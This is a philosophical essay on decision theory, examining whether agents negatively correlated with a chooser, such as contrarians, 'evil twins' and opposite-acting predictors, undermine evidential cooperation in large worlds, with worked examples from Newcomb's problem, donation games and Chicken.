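# Negatively correlated agents in acausal and multiverse-wide decisions

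## How a choice can be evidence about distant agents

Decision theory studies how agents should choose under uncertainty. Most of it concerns the effects of a choice, but part of it concerns what the choice is evidence of. If two people reason alike, one person's decision is evidence of what the other will decide, even if neither can affect the other. Writers who take this kind of evidence seriously mostly assume that a generous choice in one place is evidence of generous choices elsewhere. Negatively correlated agents are possible exceptions, because a good choice here would be evidence that they choose badly. To judge whether they matter, we first need to understand how a choice can be evidence about another agent.

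### Causal and evidential decision theory

Suppose two players sit in separate rooms, and each must either give the other $3 or take $1 for herself. They play once, cannot communicate, and care only about their own money. Each ends up with $3 if both give and $1 if both take. If only one takes, she ends up with $4 and the other gets nothing. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because each player gets $1 more by taking, whatever the other does, yet both end up with less if both take than if both give.

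Now suppose the second player is an exact copy of the first, with the same instructions in an identical room, and both decide deterministically. They still can't influence each other, but the two outcomes in which they choose differently can no longer happen.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome. A follower of CDT starts with some probability p that her copy gives. Since her choice has no effect on the copy, she uses the same p to evaluate both options. Giving is worth 3p dollars and taking is worth 3p + 1, so she takes, whatever p is. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that one chooses it. A follower of EDT expects $3 if she gives and $1 if she takes, so she gives.

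The standard test case for the two theories is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) replaces the money with medicine. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a highly reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes yields one more dose than taking B alone, whatever B contains, and a follower of CDT takes both. Taking only B is strong evidence that it holds the ten doses, so a follower of EDT takes only B.

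In both theories the agent multiplies the value V of each possible outcome O by a probability and adds up the results. They differ only in the probability. For an act A, MacAskill and colleagues write:

- causal expected value of A = Σ P(A ⇒ O) × V(O)
- evidential expected value of A = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

Here A ⇒ O means "if the agent were to do A, O would occur", and P(O | A) is the conditional probability of O given A. P(A ⇒ O) and P(O | A) differ only when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

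Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers endorsed taking both boxes and only 20% endorsed taking one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take both. He finds the arguments against CDT much stronger. Negatively correlated agents are a problem only for people who give at least some weight to EDT or something close to it. Someone convinced of CDT would not base her choice on what it indicates about people she cannot affect.

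### The donation game and the evidence shift

The argument does not need exact copies, which are rare. Oesterheld works mainly with a game adapted from Hofstadter (1985), who first published it in a column of June 1983. A game master writes to 20 people and asks each to reply with either C for cooperate or D for defect, without consulting the others. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. The game master explains in the letter that the players were picked because they think alike about odd problems of this sort. Each player cares only about her own bank balance.

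If k of the other players cooperate, a player receives 2k dollars by cooperating and 2k + 5 by defecting. Defecting pays $5 more for every k, so it is the dominant choice. If all 20 players reason this way and defect, each gets $5. If all 20 cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. A player gets the most, $43, by defecting while everyone else cooperates, and gets the least, nothing, by cooperating alone.

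Hofstadter's answer was that the players should cooperate because similar reasoners will probably choose alike, an idea he called superrationality. He compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it, and who expect anyone else who does the sum correctly to get the same one. In his version, the players knew only that all of them were rational. Oesterheld prefers to argue from the similarity of the players' ways of deciding, since outside a thought experiment there is no authority to certify that everyone is rational. He also doubts that real players would often be similar enough for one player's choice to show with certainty what the others will choose.

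The useful question is therefore how much a choice indicates about another player. Call this the evidence shift, d:

d = P(the other does X | the chooser does X) − P(the other does X | the chooser does not do X)

For an exact copy d is 1, and for someone whose decision is unrelated to the chooser's it is 0. If a player thinks that each of the others has a 60% chance of cooperating given that she cooperates, and a 40% chance given that she defects, then d is 0.2 for each of them. By cooperating she gives up $5, but she should expect 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 more cooperators, worth $7.60 to her. If d is the same for every other player, cooperation pays on EDT whenever 38d exceeds 5, which means d must be above roughly 0.13. If d varies between players, the sum of their values must exceed 2.5.

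The probabilities in this formula are the chooser's degrees of belief. Oesterheld points out that a correlation between decisions makes sense only on this reading. Anyone who watched two similar agents repeatedly make the same decision would record no correlation, because neither agent's behaviour would vary. The shift measures what someone who has seen neither decision would learn about one from the other.

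The evidence a choice gives about other agents also depends on why the chooser makes it. Someone who cooperates because she accepts the superrational argument learns nothing about players who have never heard of it or who reject it. Oesterheld imagines a player, Dennis, who tries to exempt himself with the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". His choice makes it more likely that a player called Dana is exempting herself in the same way, using her own name, so it gives him evidence of more defection. Deciding what counts as another agent "doing X" is therefore part of the problem, and Oesterheld suspects that no simple general rule for it exists.

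Other information can eliminate this shift. In another of his stories, a player walks to the post office with her C on a postcard, and the postal worker, whose predictions are almost never wrong, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, because the probability that a given player cooperates is about the same whether she cooperates or not. So d falls to nearly zero, and a follower of EDT changes her card to D. But the postal worker tells every player something similar, they all reason this way, and nearly all of them defect, as he predicted.

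One response is to make the agent updateless, so that it follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving its evidence. It then still sends C after talking to the postal worker if it would have wanted beforehand to commit to cooperating whatever he said.

### From twenty players to a large universe

On Earth, people usually know a good deal about how others behave from reputation and past dealings, so their own choices add little evidence. We have no such information about places whose light cannot reach us. If those places contain agents who reason as we do, our own decisions may be among the better evidence we have of what they decide.

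This is the starting point of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which is superrational cooperation with agents in causally unreachable parts of a large universe. Oesterheld called it multiverse-wide superrationality. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, uses the newer name in its *Overview* of the work. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* describes the argument as combining two ideas that seem to have no practical use separately. Many people think the universe is vast but don't think this affects what they should do, since they can influence so little of it. Many also think one should cooperate with a near-copy but treat this as a purely philosophical point, since near-copies hardly ever turn up. But a vast universe may contain many near-copies, or at least many similar reasoners. The argument does not strictly require EDT. In functional decision theory,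 for instance, the relevant question is whether two agents' choices are logically connected, and its proponents seem to reach similar conclusions about near-copies.

Agents this far apart cannot send each other $2, but each can promote what the other values in her own part of the universe. Oesterheld gives the example of a person who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. With the same effort, she can produce either one unit of what she values or 100 units of what other agents value, such as art or science. Somewhere else, he supposes, an agent who cares about art lives in a world already full of it, and could relieve a great deal of suffering there while giving up little of what she values. If the two think alike, the first agent's decision to help with what others value is evidence that the second decides likewise. When both help, each gets more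 of what she wants than if both had kept to their own projects. The example assumes that each cares about what happens in the other's part of the universe, since otherwise she would gain nothing from the other's help.

Distant choices can also matter without trade between different values. MacAskill and colleagues consider an altruist who faces the boxes of medicine and wants lives saved wherever they are. If people like her elsewhere face boxes of their own, then her taking one box is evidence that they do too, and that more people live. This raises the stakes on EDT but not on CDT. MacAskill and colleagues use this difference to argue for acting on EDT even when one thinks CDT more likely to be correct, an argument they call the Wager. It does not require a multiverse. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 human lives of normal length in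 the future.

With numbers like these the shift for any one agent can be minute. Oesterheld grants that perhaps 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us at all on whether to cooperate, many of them because they have never thought about superrationality. Suppose that a billion are left over, and that cooperating here makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate. The expected number of additional cooperators is then

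1,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000,000.

In the donation game, a shift of 0.01 would have been far too small to justify giving up $5. Here it corresponds to ten million more agents cooperating, which makes cooperation worthwhile even though some agents benefit without ever cooperating.

Oesterheld argues that this reasoning doesn't depend on a tiny chance of an enormous prize swamping everything else, because if the distant agents decide largely independently of one another, a small shift for each adds up to a near-certain gain overall. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any given ball is very probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains some blue ones. Without independence, the expected figure would still be ten million, but the gain would no longer be nearly certain. The 1% is also only an illustration,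 and nobody has measured it. MacAskill and colleagues, who use the same figure in their own example, call the number of correlated agents and the degree of their correlation a thorny empirical matter.

### When the shift is negative

The evidence shift d can be negative. An agent is anti-correlated with the chooser if its d is negative, meaning that her doing X lowers the probability she assigns to its doing X. In the donation game, suppose a player assigns a shift of 0.1 to twelve of the others and −0.2 to the remaining seven. The sum is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2. If she cooperates, she gives up her $5 and should also expect slightly fewer of the others to cooperate, which costs her a further 40 cents.

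A large population makes a tiny increase in the probability that each distant agent cooperates worth acting on, but it magnifies a tiny decrease just as much. If an agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that each of a billion others is one percentage point less likely to cooperate, she should expect ten million fewer cooperators. Cooperating with the universe at large could then, on balance, be evidence of harm, in addition to whatever she gives up locally.

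Oesterheld raised the possibility of negative correlation in a short section of his 2017 paper headed "Negative correlations?". He presented it as an objection to his own proposal but did not find it convincing, and elsewhere in the paper he assumes that the more one agent cooperates, the more the others do. MacAskill and colleagues discussed it in 2021, chiefly in a footnote about people who tend to take one box when you take two. If such people were as numerous as the positively correlated ones, the two groups would cancel out, and if they were much more numerous, a follower of EDT should take both boxes. The same paper describes an "evil twin" who chooses exactly as the agent does but wants the opposite outcome. Later discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, has focused more on evil twins than on people who tend to make the opposite choice, and one complaint there is that the paper does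 not make clear whether "anti-correlated" covers both.

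## Opposite choices and opposite values

Someone's good choice can be bad news about a distant agent for two reasons. The agent may tend to do the opposite of what she does, or it may do the same thing in pursuit of opposite goals. The evidence shift d covers only what the agent does, so we also need a measure of how much its act matters to her to tell the two cases apart.

In the example of the altruist with two boxes of medicine, let X be taking only box B. For simplicity, suppose the predictor never errs, so anyone who takes only box B gets ten doses and anyone who takes both boxes gets one dose. Each dose saves a life. If a doctor in another galaxy faces the same choice, his taking only box B rather than both is worth nine lives to the altruist. Call this quantity v, which is how much better it is, by the chooser's own values, for the other agent to do X than not to.

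### What each agent contributes

An agent's contribution to the evidential value of her act is d × v. Let p be the probability that the other agent does X given that she does, and q the probability that it does X given that she does not. Let a be the value to her of what happens in its part of the world if it does X, and b the value if it does not. Her doing X then changes what she should expect from that agent by

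(pa + (1 − p)b) − (qa + (1 − q)b) = (p − q)(a − b) = d × v.

A doctor who is ten percentage points less likely to take one box if she does has a d of −0.1 and contributes −0.9 lives.

She calculates the total evidential value of her act by adding these products to the value of what it achieves locally. This works only if the overall value is the sum of what each agent contributes, an assumption Treutlein (2023) calls additive separability in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The assumption holds for someone who wants the most total well-being, but not for someone who cares about average well-being across the universe, or who thinks a good matters less the more of it exists elsewhere. For the latter two, the v of one agent depends on what all the others do.

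Both d and v can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. In the table, the poisoners face the same predictor and the same numbers of doses, but the boxes contain poison instead of medicine, and each dose kills one person. The contrarians go through the altruist's reasoning and then do the opposite of what it recommends.

| Agent | d | v (lives) | d × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good twin: a doctor who chooses as the altruist does | +1 | +9 | +9 |
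| Anti-correlated agent who shares her values: a contrarian doctor | −1 | +9 | −9 |
| Evil twin: a poisoner who chooses as she does | +1 | −9 | −9 |
| Agent inverted in both respects: a contrarian poisoner | −1 | −9 | +9 |

The contrarian poisoner counts in the altruist's favour. If she takes one box, she should expect him to take both, which leaves him with one dose of poison instead of ten. He is anti-correlated with her, but he is not an opposed agent, because her good choice is good news about him. Counting anti-correlated agents as opposed agents would therefore wrongly include contrarian poisoners and omit evil twins.

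An agent can also be highly correlated with the chooser yet contribute nothing. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who believes that no classical computation can be conscious and therefore doesn't care what happens in purely computational universes. Their inhabitants may reason about Newcomb's problem just as he does, but nothing they do matters to him, so v is zero.

The rule also shows that a familiar formula fails when d is negative. For a one-shot exchange between two agents, Oesterheld derives the condition that the benefit one receives from the other's cooperation must exceed the cost of one's own cooperation divided by d. If each is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, then d is 0.6 and the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost. He assumes that d is positive. If d were −0.2, the formula would require only that the benefit exceed −5 times the cost, which is true of any benefit, so it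 would favor cooperating with everyone who tends to do the opposite. The error comes from dividing by d without reversing the inequality, as a negative d requires. The undivided condition, "d times the benefit must exceed the cost", correctly implies that cooperating with such an agent is never worthwhile.

When the chooser doesn't know which kind of agent is out there, she has to multiply d by v for each kind before averaging. Suppose half of the other agents are good twins and half are contrarian poisoners. The averages of d and v are both zero, yet every agent contributes +9. If half are evil twins and half are contrarian doctors, both averages are again zero, but every agent contributes −9. So besides how often agents choose as she does and how often they share her values, she needs to know whether the same agents do both.

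Oesterheld argues that an agent's decision theory does not, in principle, limit its values. He allows that the two may be related in practice, but thinks it very unlikely that the relation is strong enough to matter much for ECL. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. If he is right, a poisoner's d would typically be smaller than a doctor's, and equal numbers of each would not cancel out. But the case for ECL would also be weaker, because ECL relies on correlation with agents whose values differ from one's own.

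### The sign depends on how acts are matched

In the table, the evil twin has a positive d because X means "takes one box". Suppose X instead means "does what is good by the altruist's values". When the altruist takes one box, she does X. The evil twin also takes one box, but he does not do X, because he gets ten doses of poison. When she takes both boxes, so does he, and that is the better of his two options by her values, so he does X. His d is now −1, but v is now +9, because X is by definition good by her values. The product of d and v is −9 under either definition of X.

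This holds whenever the other agent has two options, because swapping the options' labels reverses the signs of both d and v. Whether an evil twin is negatively correlated with the chooser therefore depends on how the acts are specified. Taking d from one description and v from the other would give −1 × −9 = +9, wrongly making the evil twin look like an ally.

Everyday inferences also depend on how we match people's acts. In one of Oesterheld's examples, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. Later, Bob hurts his left arm. Anna and Bob seem to do opposite things if the act is described as "uses the left hand", but the same thing if it is described as "bandages the injured arm with the healthy one". Most people would use the second description without thinking, because they know why Anna used her left hand.

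It seems clearer to describe acts by what the agent does and to leave its values to v, so that an evil twin does not count as anti-correlated. One could instead match acts by how good they are for the chooser. Every opposed agent would then have a negative d and every helpful one a positive d, so the sign of d alone would distinguish them. But to estimate d, the chooser would need to know both how the agent decides and what it wants, which require different kinds of evidence.

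Outside of thought experiments, even this may not be possible. If the other agent has five options, there is no single d. For each option o, the chooser has to multiply the change in its probability by its value to her, V(o), and add up the results:

Σ [P(the other does o | she does X) − P(the other does o | she does not)] × V(o).

She can still calculate this sum, but it is no longer clear which of the other four options is the opposite of any given option.

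Agents in different parts of a large universe will also have different options. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* suggests matching them on a more abstract choice, which is to commit to doing their best from now on for the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. This works only if such commitments are possible, the idea occurs naturally to many agents, and they are all in much the same position when they consider it. The FAQ also mentions unpublished work arguing that the differences in options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant, but the FAQ's best guess is that they only reduce ECL's expected value.

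Treutlein describes a further difficulty in working out d: an agent has to ask what a similar but not identical mind would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that mind is asking the same question about her. He concludes that she cannot neatly settle her conditional beliefs before choosing, because forming them already requires some choices. If so, she may not be able to determine even the sign of d before deciding.

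### How the terms have drifted

MacAskill and colleagues call the evil twin's decision perfectly correlated with the agent's own, which suggests that they reserve "anti-correlated" for opposite choices. A simplified example in their discussion of infinite universes supports this reading. In it, the correlated agents each save ten lives while the anti-correlated agents each save one, or the other way round. Both groups save lives, so "anti-correlated" must refer to their choices rather than their values.

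On LessWrong, the meaning of "negative correlation" has shifted. The critic who found the paper unclear on this point kept the two kinds apart at first, but in a follow-up described an identical copy with its utility function reversed as *perfectly negatively* correlated, and complained that negative correlation is badly defined. In the paper, the same agent is perfectly correlated because acts are matched by which boxes the agents take, while the follow-up matches them by whose ends they serve. Both labels are defensible, but a reader who misses this difference will misread the claims about how many such agents there are.

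The terminology can mislead even within the paper. MacAskill and colleagues argue that taking one box is still better in an infinite universe if every sufficiently large region around the agent contains more correlated than anti-correlated agents. Suppose a region contains five good twins, ten evil twins and one contrarian doctor. With fifteen correlated agents and only one anti-correlated agent, it easily meets the condition, but the contributions add up to 45 − 90 − 9 = −54 lives. The condition works only if the correlated agents mostly share the chooser's values, as they do in the lifesavers example.

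### Newcomb-type choices and cooperation games

In the cases so far, each agent has faced its own boxes and could not help with another agent's goals. In a cooperation game, each agent chooses whether to pursue its own goals or help with another agent's, and an evil twin plays a different role.

Suppose the altruist and her evil twin each have one unit of resources. Since their values are exactly opposite, a unit spent on her ends is worth +1 to her and −1 to the twin, whoever spends it. She gets 0 whether both pursue their own ends (1 − 1) or both help each other (−1 + 1). Helping the twin lowers her payoff by 2, and the twin's helping her raises it by 2, so she breaks even if d is 1 and loses 2 − 2d if the correlation is any weaker.

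In this game v is positive, and the agent whose taking one box was bad news would do her a favour by cooperating. But two agents with exactly opposite values can never both gain from a deal. If their resources are unequal, one might come out ahead, and the other would lose exactly as much. Treutlein notes that it makes no sense for agents who cannot gain from trade to take part in ECL.

Oesterheld points out that cooperation achieves nothing in zero-sum games, where one side's gain always equals the other's loss. In his example, two monarchs in separate universes use the same decision algorithm and have a hundred tons of steel each. The queen wants only paperclips and the king wants only staples. Any steel that one of them uses for the other's purpose is no longer available for their own, so neither benefits if both cooperate.

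These monarchs compete for steel, but they are not evil twins, because the queen does not mind staples and so their values are not opposite. If both face Newcomb's problem with steel in the boxes and the queen takes one box, she has evidence that the king does too and that he will make more staples. This is worth nothing to her, so his v is zero. His v would be negative if he wanted to minimise the number of paperclips in existence and could use the steel to do so. He would be a useless partner in a direct exchange with the queen in both cases, but his success at the boxes would be bad news for her only in the second.

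Oesterheld expects zero-sum situations to be rare, because a given resource usually suits one goal better than another and many goals are compatible. For instance, a society can be both happy and virtuous. This is a good reply when values merely differ, but it fails when they are exactly opposite, because anything good for one side is equally bad for the other. An agent whose values about suffering are opposite to the altruist's, but who also cares about art, could still trade with her over art.

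Evil twins can do harm in a cooperation game even when there are no gains from trade with them. Oesterheld also describes a donation game among twenty pure sadists, who receive hours of torturing someone instead of money. If their decisions are sufficiently correlated, each does best by cooperating, which increases the total amount of torture. If an altruist who reasons as they do cooperates in an ordinary donation game somewhere else, that is evidence that the sadists cooperate with one another. Their d is positive and their v is negative, as with the poisoner and his boxes, even though the altruist has nothing to trade with them.

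Arguments about agents who make opposite choices are easily misapplied to agents with opposite values, and vice versa. Oesterheld doubts that evolution would produce many agents who invert the output of their own reasoning. Even if he is right, this concerns the sign of d, and a universe without such agents could still contain many poisoners who reason perfectly well. Similarly, the argument from zero-sum games shows that an altruist has no reason to bargain with her evil twin, but she should still expect him to take one box when she does.

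## Testing whether a choice is evidence of its opposite

The evidence shift d depends on the chooser's own beliefs. To judge whether a distant agent is anti-correlated with her, she therefore has to ask how those beliefs would change if she learned what she was about to do. She also needs a reason why the other agent's choice would tend to be the opposite of hers, because difference or distance alone doesn't make d negative.

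### The updating test

Oesterheld tests for negative correlation by asking how learning one agent's choice should change an estimate of what the others choose. Suppose someone thinks that roughly 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered superrational cooperation across the universe decide to cooperate. She then learns that one of these agents, picked at random, cooperates. She would naturally raise her estimate, if only slightly. If that agent were negatively correlated with the others, she would have to lower it, which Oesterheld finds implausible given what we know.

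Say she thinks the true share is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.15%. A random agent is three times as likely to cooperate in the second case, so the news raises her probability for 0.15% to three quarters, and her estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. In general, if s is the unknown share of cooperators in a very large population, her new estimate is

E[s²] / E[s] = E[s] + Var(s) / E[s].

Variance is never negative, so her new estimate can't be lower than her old one, E[s]. The case Oesterheld calls implausible is therefore impossible for anyone with coherent beliefs, as long as the population is very large and the draw is random.

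The test is less informative than it looks, because it would give the same result even if most other agents did the opposite of what the chooser does. Suppose nine in ten of them do the opposite and the rest do the same as she does. If she has no idea what she will do, she expects half of them to cooperate. Learning that a random agent cooperates would raise her estimate, because that agent probably belongs to the majority, but learning that she herself will cooperate would lower it to 10%.

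To judge the sign of d for a particular agent, she should therefore ask about her own choice and that agent's. If she learned only that she was going to cooperate, would she think the other agent more likely to cooperate, or less? Writing C for her own cooperation, the change is

P(the other cooperates | C) − P(the other cooperates) = P(not C) × d,

so the direction of the change gives the sign of d, unless she was already certain that she would cooperate.

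### Inverted algorithms and the reasons for a choice

A contrarian can be anywhere in the universe, because he does not need contact with the chooser. His mind only has to work like hers until the last step, where he chooses the opposite.

Oesterheld doubts that evolution would produce many contrarians. This is convincing for agents that invert every verdict, since they would not live long, but less convincing for agents that invert only their verdict on superrational cooperation. Oesterheld himself argues that superrationality has few implications for dealings between agents on Earth, so natural selection would hardly select against agents that get this one question backwards. It would hardly favor them either, so we would still need some other reason to expect agents to work through an argument and then act against its conclusion.

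Many people who look like inverters make choices that are uncorrelated with the chooser's. A choice made for superrational reasons is no evidence about what people who reject those reasons will do, and Oesterheld treats this as one case of a rule that covers any reason for acting. His example is a donation game against 19 people who make fun of superrationality whenever they get the chance. They will presumably defect whether the chooser cooperates or defects, so d is zero, even though it looks like negative correlation when she cooperates and they defect. Cooperating with them wastes her $5 but has no further bad implications.

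A scoffer is anti-correlated only if his choice depends on how the superrational argument comes out, so that he would have cooperated if it had favoured defection. Somebody might be like this, for instance because he distrusts superrationalists so much that he does the opposite of what they advise. But if he doesn't work through the argument himself, he must be reacting to the superrationalists in his own part of the universe, and the chooser's decision is evidence about his decision only through theirs. If her d for them is 0.1, and he always does the opposite of what they do, her d for him is −0.1.

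The same rule helps with statistical patterns that seem to show negative correlation. A standard objection to EDT involves an imaginary gene that causes both throat abscesses and gum chewing. Abscesses kill 90% of chewers before age 50, compared with 10% of non-chewers, yet chewing protects people whether or not they have the gene. EDT seems to recommend not chewing, since chewing is evidence of having the gene. Oesterheld replies that the people in the study probably chewed because they felt like it. Someone who decides by applying EDT to the study's results chooses for a different reason, so her choice may tell her little about her genes. He compares her to someone who knows the sprinkler has been on and so can't treat wet grass as evidence of rain.

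Suppose, similarly, that we had records of many civilisations, and that one group's generosity regularly went with another group's hoarding. An altruist who gives because of an argument that nobody in the records had considered could not infer a negative d from those records, because her reasons for giving would differ from theirs and the pattern might not extend to her.

A more drastic treatment of such cases would also remove the positive correlations. *Egan and Agents*, a paper on counterexamples to both CDT and EDT, considers features that matter to the agent and correlate with her act but do not causally depend on it. Where holding such a feature fixed shows that EDT would mislead her, the paper proposes that she treat the feature as equally likely whatever she does. A distant agent's choice has these properties. If the proposal applies there, it sets d to zero for both contrarians and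 good twins, and leaves no evidential case for cooperating with anyone.

### Predictors who act against what they foresee

A predictor can also make a choice evidence of a bad outcome. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses a version of a well-known problem in which Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She dies if she and Death are in the same city, and she values her life at $1,000. Death is a perfect predictor, and he must go to the city he wrote down yesterday. Her choice can't affect his, but whichever city she chooses, she should expect to find him there.

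Death and the traveller are positively correlated in where they go. In a problem called the Frustrater, a predictor does the opposite of what the agent does. Two boxes hold $100 between them, and if the predictor expects the agent to take one box, it puts all the money in the other. If X is "picks box A", the predictor's d is −1. The difference between the two problems hardly matters, because with only two cities or two boxes we can turn either kind of problem into the other by relabelling one party's options. Neither problem fits the rule of multiplying d by v, because v depends on what the agent does. For example, Death's being in Damascus is terrible for the traveller if she stays there but good for her if she flees.

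Solomon explains in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that a follower of EDT is indifferent between the cities, because she is certain that Death will be in whichever one she picks. In Soares and Levinstein's version, fleeing costs $1, so she stays. A follower of CDT has more trouble deciding, because the more confident she is that she will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. On the account that Soares and Levinstein examine, she settles on a probability of 0.5005 of staying, and she dies whether she stays or flees.

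To be anti-correlated with the chooser in the donation game, a predictor would have to defect when it expects her to cooperate and cooperate when it expects her to defect. Its forecasts would not need to be perfect. If they are right 90% of the time, whichever she chooses, it cooperates with probability 0.1 if she cooperates and 0.9 if she defects, so d is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

It is harder to see how negative correlation could arise between agents that never interact. In Soares and Levinstein's diagram of the Death in Damascus problem, the traveller's predisposition influences both her own act and Death's, so Death must have learned what she is like. An agent can't observe this about someone whose light never reaches it, but it could simulate many kinds of minds and respond to what they do. Treutlein describes agents in acausal trade as simulating each other to reach agreement, and hostile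 agents could presumably use simulations too. But a hostile agent would have to simulate something close to the chooser without having observed her, and it would need a motive for answering cooperation with defection. Extortionists might have one, but most agents would gain nothing from it.

### Fixed numbers and the game of Chicken

Agents' choices can be negatively correlated because only a limited number of agents can make a given choice, even if no agent predicts or inverts another's choice. Suppose exactly one of three agents cooperates, and each is equally likely to be the one. If the chooser cooperates, neither of the others does. If she defects, each of the others has a 50% chance of being the cooperator. So d is 0 − 1/2 = −1/2, which is also the correlation coefficient between any two of their choices. With a thousand agents and one cooperator, d would be only −1/999 for each of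 the others. There is a general limit on how much negative correlation a large population can have.

For one agent's cooperation to be evidence that others defect, something has to keep the number of cooperators fixed. On Earth, the constraint might be a single job vacancy, which one applicant can fill only if the others don't. Agents in unreachable parts of the universe don't compete for the same places, so they could all cooperate.

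Information alone could also make the chooser's d negative. In the story, the postal worker tells her how many of the other players will defect, and d falls to about zero. Suppose he had told her instead that exactly two of the twenty cards would say C, including hers. If she cooperates, one of the other 19 does too, and if she defects, two do. Her d for each of them is then 1/19 − 2/19 = −1/19. By cooperating she gives up $5 and should expect one fewer cooperator among the others, which costs her another $2. But this requires an informant who knows the total for the whole group and leaves open who the cooperators are, and we have no such informant about the universe.

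In the game of Chicken, each player's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets $2 if both swerve and nothing if they crash. If only one swerves, she gets $1 and the other driver gets $3. The two outcomes in which only one driver swerves are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver would gain by switching alone. According to *Evolutionary game theory and the rationalist behaviorist controversy*, the players can't settle on one equilibrium through practical reasoning and need outside help, such as skilful deception. Drivers who reason alike and can't tell their roles apart will tend to make the same choice, so Chicken does not by itself make them anti-correlated.

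The concept of a dependency equilibrium can help test whether agents could coherently believe that they are negatively correlated. Spohn introduced it in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), hoping to show that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be rational. As Treutlein defines it, a dependency equilibrium is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each player's actions have the best expected payoff, given that she takes them. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in a more detailed treatment with the same main title, keep the usual assumption that the players' choices are causally independent, but let a player treat her own choice as evidence about the others'.

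Perfect negative correlation fails this condition in Chicken. If both drivers believe that exactly one of them will swerve, going straight is evidence of a $3 payoff and swerving is evidence of a $1 payoff. Both drivers therefore prefer to go straight, so they can't keep believing that one of them will swerve.

A weaker negative correlation can be stable. Suppose the drivers assign probability 1/4 to only the first swerving, 1/4 to only the second swerving, and 1/2 to a crash. A driver who swerves is then certain that the other goes straight, and gets $1. A driver who goes straight has a one-in-three chance that the other swerves, and so also expects $1. Neither option is better, so the belief is stable, with d = −1/3. With these payoffs, no symmetric dependency equilibrium has a more negative d. Both drivers do worse in this equilibrium than if their choices were independent and each swerved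 half the time, when each would expect $1.50.

The example shows that followers of EDT can consistently hold such beliefs, but it gives distant agents no reason to hold them. Those agents would still need something that makes their choices negatively correlated.

### Becoming anti-correlated on purpose

An agent might try to create the negative correlation herself, by becoming someone who does the opposite of what everyone else does and then defecting to make everyone else cooperate. Oesterheld gives several reasons why this fails, some stronger than others.

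He points out that she would also be committing herself to cooperate whenever the others defect. Suppose that in the donation game with twenty players, the other 19 all do the same thing. An inverter, who does the opposite, gets $43 if they cooperate and nothing if they defect. Someone who always defects gets $43 if they cooperate and $5 if they defect. If the others cooperate with probability p, the inverter expects 43p dollars and the defector expects 38p + 5, so inverting is worse by 5(1 − p) dollars unless it also raises p. If p starts at 10%, becoming an inverter would have to raise it to more than 20% to be better than defecting.

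Oesterheld argues that it would not raise p at all. When an agent changes her decision algorithm, the new algorithm makes the decision, and she can't also make it herself. He compares this to committing to write down the 100th digit of π and then writing 6 in order to make the digit 6. Keeping the commitment means writing whatever the digit is, so an agent who writes 6 regardless was not committed. Likewise, an agent built to do the opposite of everyone else can't defect and expect their cooperation to follow, because whether she defects depends on what they do.

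He does allow one exception. Suppose a perfect predictor tells her that the 100th digit of π is 7 if she raises her arm and 1 if she doesn't. Until she knows the digit, she can determine it, in the evidential sense, by deciding whether to raise her arm. But this works only because her decision was already correlated with the digit, whereas self-modification was supposed to create a correlation with the others.

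He also objects that she would apparently have to find out what the others decide before she could do the opposite. This would be difficult across the universe, and it would defeat her purpose, since once she knew their decisions, her own would no longer be evidence about them. The objection isn't decisive, because if she already reasons as the others do, she can run the same reasoning and reverse the result without learning what they decided.

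Oesterheld's last argument also applies to her. An agent who is not correlated with the others has no reason to modify herself, since she can just defect. An agent who is positively correlated with them should expect them to modify themselves if she does, so modifying herself is evidence of much more defection than cooperating would be. She is in much the same position as Dennis, whose attempt to exempt himself was evidence that Dana was doing the same.

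This leaves out an agent who is correlated with many others on whether to cooperate, when hardly any of them have thought of modifying themselves. By the rule about reasons, her modifying herself is no evidence that they will. She might make herself do the opposite of what she decides while they go on cooperating, and gain an extra $5. But she would gain the same $5 by defecting directly for the same private reason. So Oesterheld seems right that becoming anti-correlated has no advantage over defecting, although this doesn't prove that the agent should cooperate.

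Self-modification can work if the other players are created from the modified agent. In another of Oesterheld's thought experiments, a player learns that her opponents tomorrow will be exact copies of her, made tonight. Even a follower of CDT would commit to cooperating, because the copies inherit the commitment. She could arrange opposite choices in the same way, for instance by resolving to defect if she wakes up behind the only red door and to cooperate otherwise. In both cases, her resolution causes the copies' choices. The inhabitants of distant regions are not created from her, and Oesterheld notes that a commitment of this kind does not extend to them.

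### Negative by whose lights?

Two agents may disagree about whether they are anti-correlated, even if neither has made a mistake, because they know different things. A predictor who has already worked out what the chooser will do learns nothing about her from his own decision, so his d for her is about zero. If he then does the opposite of what he foresees, her d for him is close to −1.

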